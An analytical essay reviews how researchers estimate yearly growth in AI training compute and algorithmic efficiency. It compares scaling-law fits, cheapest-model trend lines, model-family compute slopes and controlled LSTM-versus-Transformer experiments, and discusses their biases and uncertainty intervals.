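If the largest run keeps using the same share of its developer's chips, its compute grows each year by the growth in the developer's fleet times the growth in run length. With run lengths growing 1.4× a year, compute grows 5.6× a year if the fleet grows 4×, as OpenAI's recently has, and 3.5× if it grows 2.5×, in line with chip sales. Growth of 5× a year is therefore plausible while run lengths are still rising, but only if the leading developers keep expanding their fleets faster than the industry as a whole. Once run lengths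 level off, perhaps around 2027, the range falls to 2.5–4×. Even if fleets still grew 4× a year, developers would then have to raise the share of chips in their largest run by a quarter every year to keep compute growing at 5×.

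## Estimating the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to determine than training compute, which a model's developer knows roughly even if it keeps the figure secret. Efficiency depends on how much compute an older recipe (the methods and data together) would have needed for the same result, and hardly anyone trains old recipes at modern scale. Analysts therefore have to infer it from each model's performance, training compute and release date, and errors in any of these affect the fitted growth rate.

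### Why compute and methods are hard to separate

Suppose a model's performance P rises with the logarithm of its training compute C:

P = k·ln(C) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the recipe. If better methods and data raise b by Δb in a year, efficiency grows by a factor of exp(Δb/k) that year, because the old recipe would need that many times as much compute to match the new one.

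Developers have increased compute and improved their methods at the same time. If ln(C) grows by f a year, performance improves each year by k·f from added compute plus Δb from better methods. An analyst can measure the total from a chart of leading models, but not how much comes from each source. Crediting more of the improvement to compute raises k and lowers Δb, and both changes reduce the estimated efficiency growth. To separate the two sources, the analyst needs models far from the usual trend, such as small recent models or very large old ones, but few very large old models exist.

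The main methods differ mostly in how they handle k. One estimates it from all the models at once, another takes it from families of models that share a recipe, and a third avoids needing it by comparing only models of similar performance.

### Early measurements on image recognition

The first estimates came from image recognition. Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented well-known open-source image classifiers and measured the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) recounts their finding that the requirement had fallen 44-fold. Over about seven years, that is a 1.7-fold reduction per year.

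Measuring how much compute a newer model needs to match an older one comes close to observing efficiency directly, but only for one old target. On a translation test, Hernandez and Brown found that a 2017 Transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, an efficiency gain of almost 4× a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) instead fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition test. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 9 months, an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives their 95 per cent interval as 4 to 25 months, which is 1.4× to 8× a year. The interval includes the earlier estimate of 1.7×, but compounded over five years, the two central estimates differ by a factor of about 7.

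### A scaling law with terms for time

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues extended the statistical approach to language models. (Anson Ho also led the Rosetta Stone paper on benchmarks, with a different team.) They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and A, B, α and β are constants.

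They then let the last two terms shrink with the release date Y, counted from a reference year Y₀:

L = E + (A/N^α)·e^(−p(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β)·e^(−q(Y − Y₀))

The constants p and q are the yearly rates at which better methods reduce the two error terms. A later model therefore performs as if it had more parameters and more data than it really has:

- **Effective parameters:** N_eff = N·e^((p/α)(Y − Y₀))
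- **Effective data:** D_eff = D·e^((q/β)(Y − Y₀))

Setting each exponential equal to 2 gives the doubling times:

T_N = (α/p)·ln 2 and T_D = (β/q)·ln 2

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Growth rates are inversely proportional to doubling times, which gives

T = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

For example, if effective parameters double every 24 months and effective data doubles every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months. This means the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8 months.

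The ratios p/α and q/β play the same role as Δb/k. Each divides an effect of time by an effect of scale, so an error in the scaling exponents makes the ratio wrong even if the effect of time is exactly right.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues gathered results for more than 400 models on three text collections: WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. Dropping models with missing information left 231 from 2012 to 2023. They then kept at most three models per paper, since models from the same paper tend to share methods, which removed about 50 more. They compared around 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss. Their preferred version gives each text collection its own A and B but shares the other constants, and it sets E to zero because the data could not determine it.

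With this version, the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, an efficiency gain of 2.7× a year. The 95 per cent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to gains of 1.8× to 6.3× a year. The 2× to 6× range that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* quotes from a 2024 study is almost certainly this interval.

The estimate depends heavily on having many models of different kinds. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues excluded Transformers, which removed about half the data, the central estimate barely moved, to 8.8 months, but the interval now ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months. A negative halving time means efficiency got worse, as it did in some resamples. Such intervals are hard to read in months, because a rate just above zero has a huge positive halving time and a rate just below zero a huge negative one. An interval for the slope avoids this problem.

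The split between parameters and data is even less certain. In his 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho says most of the gain seemed to come from using data better, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed that result. The combined rate was more stable. Like most such estimates, it includes gains from better data.

A more serious objection is that the equation gives every model released on the same date the same efficiency, although some developers clearly have better methods and data than others. If those developers also train the largest models, the fit attributes some of that advantage to compute and underestimates efficiency growth. If developers with weaker methods compensate with more compute, the fit overestimates it. According to Ho, who calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that true growth could be as much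 as nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Dividing the logarithmic slope by nine would reduce 3× a year to about 1.13×.

The estimated pace implies that better methods improved efficiency about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023. This total is also an extrapolation, because the dataset contains no direct comparison showing even a 10,000-fold gain. Such a comparison would require training a very large model with 2014 methods.

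### How the published interval grew

The 2024 paper has two main versions, a March preprint and a December version for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Both give a headline halving time of about 8 months, but the headline interval widened from 5–14 months in the preprint to 2–22 months in the conference abstract. The detailed results show that this widening reflects more than greater uncertainty about the same estimate.

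| Version | Fit | Halving time (months) | Interval (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred equation | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
| Preprint | ten best equations pooled | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| Conference | preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| Conference | wider set of equations pooled | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |

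The preprint's headline interval comes from one equation. The conference abstract's interval matches the pooled result, which also accounts for uncertainty about which equation is right. The preprint's pooled interval was already wide, with a slow end about 12 times its fast end, compared with 13 times in the conference version. Ho attributes the later width to updated data, but most of the change in the headline interval comes from reporting the pooled interval instead of the single-equation one.

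Ho's 2026 review gives the paper's interval as 1.5× to 64× a year, which is equivalent to a halving time of 2–22 months. A halving time of 2 months means six halvings a year, or 64×, and one of 22 months means about 1.5×. The conference abstract gives the confidence level as 90 per cent, but the paper's text and Ho's review give it as 95 per cent.

The headline doubling time stayed at about 8 months, but the preferred estimate of growth rose from 2.7× to 3.9× a year in the conference version. Over five years, that raises the implied growth from roughly 140-fold to roughly 900-fold. Whitfill also found a bug in the code, though Ho says that fixing it made little difference.

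The pooled interval is better for forecasting because it includes some specification uncertainty, the spread of results across defensible models. Its fast end, 64× a year, isn't believable as a forecast because it would mean about a billion-fold gain in five years. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues are also sceptical of the fastest rates, but that is a judgment, and the data don't exclude them. The older interval is still used, for example in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026.

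### Lines through the cheapest models

Aaron Scher avoids both the scaling law and k in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher measured how quickly developers learned to reach an existing level of performance with less compute:

1. Choose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
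2. List by date the models that reach it and have a reasonably reliable compute estimate.
3. Keep the first of them, and after that only models that used less compute than every earlier one on the list.
4. Fit a line to the logarithm of their compute against release date. The slope is the rate at which the compute needed falls.
5. Repeat for scores of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 65, then combine the slopes.

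The table shows six of the thresholds.

| Score to reach | Models that reach it | Models used for the line | Dates | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 8.6× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16.5× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
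| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2.1× |

The median across all the thresholds is 16× a year. The weighted mean of the logarithmic slopes gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×. Scher chose the weights by judgment and gave no weight to the highest thresholds, where each line was fitted to only two models.

The weighted mean depends heavily on the threshold of 45. Leaving out that threshold and keeping the other weights lowers the mean from 57× to about 25×. The median of 16× is a safer summary of these lines because it hardly changes when the threshold is removed, since one extreme slope counts no more than any other slope above the middle.

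The 30,000× figure starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of compute. In February 2025 it became the first model in the data to score 45. About a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also reached 45 and, by the available estimates, used far less compute. That difference mostly reflects how much compute xAI used, rather than a week of progress in the field. By September the fitted line had fallen roughly 300-fold, and converting that seven-month fall to a yearly rate nearly squares it. Grok 3 explains only part of the result, since the rate is still above 3,000× a year without it.

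Ho, Denain and colleagues give a clearer example of the same problem in the Rosetta Stone paper. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would grow by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year.

Growth rates fitted to only a few models can also change greatly when one model is removed. For the threshold of 10, which has only three models, removing each in turn and refitting gives rates from 1.2× to 10 million× a year. For the threshold of 15, which has six models, the range is only 8× to 13×.

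Other problems affect many thresholds in the same direction, so taking a median doesn't remove them. The method keeps the model that used the least compute at each stage, so a model whose compute is underestimated is more likely to be kept. An early version of the analysis gave around 200× a year until Scher corrected the compute figures for a few small models. Some lines also start with too much compute. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the index, yet it is the starting point for the thresholds of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because earlier, weaker models that used less compute lack either a score or a compute estimate.

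The index also somewhat favours newer models, because it includes tests of skills that developers weren't training for in 2023 and because developers may tune newer models to known benchmarks.

Comparing models from one company avoids some of these difficulties. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. That corresponds to an efficiency gain of about 40× a year. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it costs more to run despite being smaller. The extra compute used to run it therefore offsets part of the saving in training compute.

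All nine thresholds that Scher weighted give at least 8.6× a year, so 3× looks too slow for this kind of progress, even allowing for substantial upward bias. Scher's overall estimate for the coming year was 20×, with an 80 per cent interval of 2× to 200×. That interval is wider than the gap between the median and the weighted mean, which is sensible given how much the lines differ.

### A compute slope taken from model families

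Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from models that share a recipe. Meta's Llama models come in families of different sizes trained with the same methods and data, so differences in performance within a family should mostly reflect compute. Using the capability scale they had built from 38 benchmarks, they went through three steps:

1. Within each family, fit capability against the logarithm of compute to get k. The average over Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 was 0.168.
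2. For each model in the wider dataset, subtract k·ln(C) from its capability. What remains is b, the quality of its recipe.
3. Fit b against release date for the most capable models of their time. It rose by 0.297 a year.

The efficiency gain is then exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. The result changes a lot with the family that supplies k.

| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Efficiency growth per year | 95% interval |
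|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× | 2× to 10× |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× | 1× to 10× |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× | 7× to 50× |

Over five years, growth rates of 4× and 20× a year differ by a factor of about 3,000. The average k is based on only twelve models, four from each family. The intervals account for error in the slope of b but not for error in k, which Ho, Denain and colleagues identify as the main source of uncertainty. They are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Without it, the estimate would be between 4× and 5× a year.

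The equation at the start of this section shows why the estimate depends so heavily on k. The capability of leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year. With k at 0.168, an unchanged recipe would have needed exp(0.55/0.168), or about 26 times, as much compute each year to keep up. If actual compute grew about 4.5× a year, better methods and data must account for the remaining factor of about 6. With the Llama 3.1 value of k, the recipe would have needed about 98× as much compute each year, which leaves a factor of 22 for methods and data. With the Llama 2 value, it would have needed about 16×, which leaves a factor of 3.5. These rough results nearly match the table.

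This method estimates efficiency growth by dividing growth in effective compute by growth in training compute. If compute grew 5× a year instead of 4.5×, the efficiency estimate would fall from 5.9× to 5.3×, and effective compute growth would stay at 26×. A forecaster who combines a compute slope from one study with an efficiency slope from another loses this offset and can count the same progress twice.

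Ho, Denain and colleagues tried several other ways of using their data:

| Choice | Growth per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|
| Main method | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Main method, with distilled models included | 5× | – |
| Models with the best recipes instead of the most capable ones | 9× | 3× to 40× |
| k from all models, most capable models | 2.7× | 1.1× to 6.5× |
| k from all models, models with the best recipes | 3.5× | 2.6× to 4.8× |
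| One regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| Lines through the cheapest models | 10× | 2× to 400× |

The method with the narrowest range, 2.6× to 4.8×, has a known bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so fitting capability against compute alone attributes some of the recipes' effect to compute. The resulting k of 0.22 is too high, which makes efficiency growth look too slow. The combined regression also includes release date, and its results imply a k of about 0.12 and growth of 20×. However, compute and release date rose together, so their effects are hard to separate. Both estimates use a large number of models, which makes their intervals look more reliable than they are.

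Scher objects that the main method relies on only twelve models to estimate k, while Ho, Denain and colleagues put the cheapest-model lines in an appendix because those lines have too little data. The criticism is fair, but models from one family offer a much cleaner comparison than models from different companies. More families with published compute would therefore help more than a longer list of unrelated models.

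Ho's review also includes a simpler comparison between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. The two models used about the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho uses the relation between compute and MMLU scores among earlier GPT models to estimate an efficiency gain of 2× to 5× a year. This method similarly takes the slope for compute from a family of models, but it relies on one benchmark and one pair of models.

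### What each rate measures

The estimates of 3×, 6× and 16× a year partly answer different questions.

| Method | Years | Measure of performance | Training whose gains it includes | Kind of progress | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law with time terms | 2012 to 2023 | loss on standard texts | pretraining | average across published models | about 3× |
| Cheapest-model lines (Scher) | 2023 to 2025 | average of ten benchmarks | pretraining and some post-training | catching up | 16× (median) |
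| Slope from model families | from 2023 | scale built from 38 benchmarks | pretraining and some post-training | leading | 6× |

Matching an existing model can be much easier than building the first model that good. A developer can train a new model on the existing model's answers, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the performance of Google's BERT with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a more than 30-fold gain if only the small model's compute is counted. But this was possible only because BERT already existed, and it wouldn't have helped anyone build a better model than BERT with the same budget. Followers also know in advance that the goal is reachable, and they can often read how someone else reached it.

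Distilled models belong in a forecast of how soon others will match today's leaders. In a forecast of the leaders themselves, including them can overstate the gains from better methods, because some of those gains depend on someone else's larger training run. The main Rosetta Stone estimate excludes models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation, and even leading models may have learned partly from larger ones.

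Estimates also differ in how they treat post-training. Ho reports that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. A one-time gain of that size within a two-year record multiplies the measured yearly rate by about 3.2, so steady pretraining progress of 3× a year would appear as nearly 10× a year. The 2024 paper excludes such gains by design. The newer studies capture some of them through benchmark scores, but their compute figures mostly omit the extra training that produced them, which makes efficiency growth look faster.

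Prices for using models provide a different measure of efficiency. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3× a year, after restricting the comparison to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats this estimate as agreeing with the pretraining rate because the two are close, and pools them. The agreement is weak evidence about training, because a developer can reach the same score at a lower running cost by training a smaller model for longer, which may increase training compute.

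Ho's estimate from February 2026 is the newest estimate of the rate in *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject. His best guess of around 10× a year covers all training, so it isn't a revision of the 3× for pretraining. The 3× to 60× range in *The Closing Window* runs from a pretraining average to Scher's weighted mean for catching up, so it isn't an error band around one number. That paper is about how soon people could train dangerous models on small, unmonitored clusters, so the catch-up rate, including any gains from distillation, is the relevant one. The slower rate for leading models is relevant to forecasting what the largest developers will build next.

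## Testing whether algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate

Each of these rates comes from fitting one slope to all the years of data. A forecaster who extends the slope assumes that efficiency grew steadily during those years, and that it will keep growing whatever happens to training compute. There is little evidence for the first assumption, and experiments give some reason to doubt the second.

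### Separate rates before and after a cutoff year

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues ran the most direct test on their language-model data from 2012 to 2023. They added a variable to their preferred equation that lets the halving time differ between models published before and after a cutoff year, and tried cutoffs at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. The central estimates showed faster progress after every cutoff, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, but they called the test underpowered, so a weaker speed-up remains possible.

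The Transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, is an obvious candidate cause of the 2017 result. The same paper estimates that the Transformer cut the compute needed 7.2-fold (95 per cent interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of progress at the average rate. But the data are sparse before 2017, and because that year was picked as the largest difference among five cutoffs, the result must meet a stricter threshold than if the cutoff had been chosen in advance.

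The interval for the whole record, 1.8× to 6.3× a year, gives a rough idea of how weak the test is. Halving the window makes the error in a fitted slope about 2.8 times as large. With two separate fits, the yearly rate would have to change by a factor of about 12 to be detectable at the 95 per cent level. The actual test shares its scaling exponents between the two sides, so it can probably detect smaller changes, but it could easily miss a doubling of the rate.

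The fit without Transformers cannot show whether progress was steady apart from that innovation, because its interval runs from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Converted to yearly rates, the two ends are 0.76× (methods getting worse) and 1.27×, and the central estimate of 2.6× does not fall between them.

### Why a change of pace is hard to see

Release date and training compute rise together, which makes their separate effects hard to estimate. If the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error of the time effect is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.9 makes the standard error 2.3 times as large, and a correlation of 0.97 makes it 4 times as large.

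The overlap can also produce a change of pace that never happened. Suppose an analyst uses a fixed value k̂ for the gain in performance from extra compute, when the true value is k. If compute grows at rate f and efficiency at rate r, both in natural logarithms, the analyst's estimate of efficiency growth is

r̂ = (k/k̂)·(r + f) − f

This equals r only if k̂ is right. Suppose true efficiency growth stays at 3× a year while compute growth slows from 5× to 2.5× a year. If k̂ is 25 per cent too high, efficiency growth appears to rise from 1.75× to 2.0×. If k̂ is 20 per cent too low, it appears to fall from 5.9× to 5.0×. An analyst who finds a change in efficiency growth should therefore check whether compute growth changed at the same time.

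Models trained with unusual amounts of compute for their date would help separate the two effects, but they are scarce. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a discussion of the ImageNet estimates, explains that techniques developed for large models often do worse than older ones when scaled down, so few people have a reason to perfect small models with new methods. Creating the missing models later would also be hard, because a modern recipe run at a small scale may not be the best one for that scale.

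Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, works out how differences in methods between laboratories affect the 2024 scaling-law fit. He keeps only the term for training data, so that

ln L = ln B − β·ln D − q·t − β·ε

where t is the release date, q is the yearly improvement and ε measures how much better a laboratory uses its data than the average for that date. The growth rate of data efficiency is q/β. Analysts can't observe ε. If it rises with D, the estimate of β comes out too high and efficiency growth too low.

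The bias could also go the other way, because a lab with much better methods can release the leading model after training it on a modest dataset. Whitfill finds arguments for both directions and doesn't claim to know which is right.

He ran simulations with the release dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, setting true efficiency growth at 0.45 a year in natural logarithms, or about 1.6×. The fit gave 0.165 (1.2×) when the correlation between ln D and ε was 0.5, and 0.93 (2.5×) when it was −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories are assumed to differ, but selection can bias the estimate a lot. A change in the correlation over time could also produce a false break. If the best-funded laboratories gradually came to have the best methods too, the correlation would rise, and steady progress would look like a slowdown.

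The claim that true growth could be nine times slower is much less certain than the general point. Experiments with fixed methods give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 fit gives about 0.04. Dividing q by the larger number gives a growth rate one-ninth as high, which Whitfill calls a first-pass estimate. But the two exponents aren't directly comparable, because the experiments subtract the irreducible loss before measuring how fast the rest falls, while the 2024 fit sets that loss to zero, which lowers its exponent.

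Whitfill's own equations also rule out selection as the whole explanation. In a large sample, the fit gets the total yearly improvement right even when it splits it wrongly, so

β̂·s + q̂ = β·s + q

where s is the yearly growth of ln D and the hats mark fitted values. Raising β from 0.04 to 0.37 has to lower q as well. With the fitted data-efficiency growth of roughly 0.9 a year, q turns negative once datasets grow more than about 12 per cent a year, and they grew far faster than that. Methods would then have been getting worse for a decade, which nobody believes. Much of the gap between the exponents must have other causes, and a ninefold correction is probably far too large.

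### What experiments with old and new designs found

Whitfill's preferred remedy is an experiment in which researchers choose the methods and the compute themselves. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which innovations made up the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study had extrapolated for its period.

The researchers first took a small Transformer and removed modern components one at a time, such as the normalization method and the method for tracking word order. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate savings, including the switch from an LSTM (the standard design for text before the Transformer), predicted a 21.7-fold gain. The measured gain from all the changes together was 7.9-fold, because the improvements partly overlapped. Adding published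 estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) raised the total to about 76-fold. That leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

They then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The largest model was about a quarter of the size of the smallest GPT-2. To match the loss that a Transformer reaches with about 10^15 FLOP, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute. To match the lower loss that a Transformer reaches with about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 29 times as much. An earlier version of the paper reported these ratios as 6.3 and 26. The Transformer's advantage is therefore scale-dependent, meaning that it grows with the size of the run.

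Gundlach and colleagues found that neither removing the post-2017 components from the Transformer nor switching to an older optimizer changed the slope of its scaling curve much. Most of the small improvements seem to save about the same share of compute at any size, at least within the range they tested.

Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the paper's figure for a typical notable model of 2023, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. Two innovations account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes 352-fold, and a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data contributes another 3.7-fold. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that parameters and data should grow equally. The efficiency lost by following the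 older advice grows with scale, though it isn't clear how many developers followed it.

Everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Growth over the whole period averages 2.1× a year, compared with the 2024 study's headline figure of 2.8×. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give in ten years.

### How a single switch can look like steady progress

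The experimental curves have the form

L − E = A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss and C the training compute. A larger α means a steeper fall. Gundlach and colleagues measured an α of 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the saving:

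G = (A_LSTM/A_T)^(1/0.067) · C^(0.093/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is constant and the exponent on C is about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 2.4.

If compute grows exponentially, so that log10(C) rises by g a year, then log10(G) rises by 0.39·g a year. The saving follows a straight line on a logarithmic chart, as it would if researchers kept finding improvements at a steady rate. But in this example they made one discovery before the line began and have only scaled it up since.

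| Growth in compute per year | Growth in measured efficiency from the one switch |
|---|---|
| 5× | 1.9× |
| 4.1× | 1.7× |
| 2.5× | 1.4× |
| none | none |

Gundlach and colleagues use 4.1×, the trend for notable models, and get a little less, about 1.6× a year. They also show that the result depends on the older recipe chosen for comparison. A series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, with no annual gain. Both figures are correct, but only the second is useful for estimating future gains, because a developer planning next year's model starts from today's recipe.

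The main consequence for forecasts is that the efficiency slope depends on the compute slope. If compute growth falls from 5× to 2.5× a year, as it could once training runs stop getting longer, this part of efficiency growth falls from 1.9× to 1.4× a year. A forecaster who lowers only the compute slope overestimates effective compute by a factor of almost 4 after five years.

The issue matters even more for scenarios in which compute stops growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI systems doing AI research could keep accelerating progress with a fixed stock of chips. Progress keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth rates and in 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth. The paper takes these rates from published estimates, made while compute was growing fast, and says that its model doesn't cover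 limits on training compute. If part of the measured efficiency growth came from larger training runs, that part would disappear in the scenario the paper studies.

### How far the small experiments can be trusted

The largest LSTM run used about 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 result extrapolates the curve by five orders of magnitude. Ho, in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, calls this extrapolation heroic. Scale dependence may change at larger scales, so a gap that widens between 10^15 and 10^17 FLOP could stop widening at 10^20.

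The totals are also very sensitive to the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent in either direction, holding the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The earlier version of the paper gave a gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3,360-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in the later version. The lower compute level accounts for only about a factor of 2 of that difference, so the rest must come from changes to the experiments or the calculation.

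Over eleven years, though, the range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold works out to only 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The average changed little between versions, from 2.23× to about 2.1× a year. The experiments are too small to settle how much the Transformer saves at modern scale, but the yearly average can be estimated without a precise figure for that saving.

The effect of tuning is harder to quantify. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and much less time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues accept that an extensive search at every size might find better LSTM settings. If those settings helped larger LSTMs most, the gap between the exponents would shrink.

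The historical data can't settle whether algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the performance of held-out models nearly as well as the version with fixed exponents. Their estimate of the Transformer's advantage hardly varies with scale, from 6.6-fold at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold at 10^25, but their equation only allows the Transformer to lower the loss by a fixed percentage. Ho, Denain and colleagues wanted to check newer benchmark data for scale dependence but had too few starting models at different scales.

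Some indirect evidence supports the idea that new methods save more compute in larger runs. If they do, measured progress should be faster for more demanding targets. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet study, gives halving times for five levels of accuracy.

| Accuracy to reach | Halving time (months) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9× |
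| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000× |

The rise from 2.9× to 4.7× is consistent with scale dependence. The last row is more likely an artefact like the one Grok 3 caused in the cheapest-model lines, because 88 per cent was about the limit of the best models at the time. The same problem could affect the 84 per cent row, so the rise is only weak support for scale dependence.

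### Whether efficiency growth has sped up since 2024

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has claimed that growth in algorithmic efficiency has sped up. In 2025 he recalled that his team had estimated efficiency growth of about 1.68× a year in 2020, and guessed that it had since risen to about 4×. He can see unpublished results, but he gave no data.

Public data on capabilities support the same conclusion. Capabilities on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale rose by 0.35 units a year until April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Nothing suggests that training compute also grew faster after that date. The table shows how much of the growth is left for better methods and data to explain under three of their values of k, assuming compute grew 4.5× a year throughout.

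| Value of k | Implied efficiency growth before April 2024 | Implied efficiency growth after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 (Llama 3.1) | 4.1× | 70× |
| 0.168 (average) | 1.8× | 14× |
| 0.20 (Llama 2) | 1.3× | 7× |

Efficiency growth speeds up sharply in every row. The levels are nearly worthless as estimates, because the calculation attributes the entire increase in pace to methods and data and assumes that k stayed the same when developers began training models to reason. The break in pace also comes from a method that often detects breaks that don't exist.

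The speed-up may also have been a single step. Over eighteen months, the difference between growth of 1.8× and 14× a year compounds to about 20-fold. Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold gain on some benchmarks, which would account for about three-quarters of that difference on a logarithmic scale. After such a step, growth should return to its old rate. Epoch AI later estimated gains of 14 index points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others, which suggests that the faster growth lasted longer than a single step would. But some of that growth came from unrecorded compute for reasoning training, which developers were also increasing.

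Some of the capability gain also came from spending more each time a model runs. *The Price of Progress* finds that scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, rose about half as fast after adjusting for the cost of running the test. The adjustment made much less difference on a mathematics test and a programming test.

The same paper's estimate that efficiency grows 3× a year matches the older pretraining rate, but this does not necessarily mean that growth has not sped up. The estimate comes from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. Gundlach and three colleagues regressed the logarithm of the cost of running a benchmark on the score and the date, using only models that no earlier model beat on both score and price. They found that costs fell 5× to 10× a year, and adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware reduced this to 3×.

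The 3× figure is a poor guide to progress in training efficiency because it comes from the cost of running models. It also averages over very different rates. With closed models included, costs fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group on GPQA-Diamond and 1.7× a year for the lowest.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, attributes most of the 3× to distillation. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them also improve and pass scores that used to require a large, expensive model.

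Byrnes doubts that training efficiency has grown exponentially. He describes the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction as large one-time gains whose value rises with scale. He estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 amount to less than tenfold, or about 30 per cent a year. He allows up to 3× for mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5× for five smaller changes and another 2× for tricks that Gundlach and colleagues left out.

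He suspects that Amodei's 4× partly counts the same progress twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization drops from 60 to 40 per cent because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and its engineers bring it back to 60. The company might record a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who compares utilization before and after would see no gain. Multiplying that 1.5-fold gain by the growth in the company's compute would overstate its effective compute.

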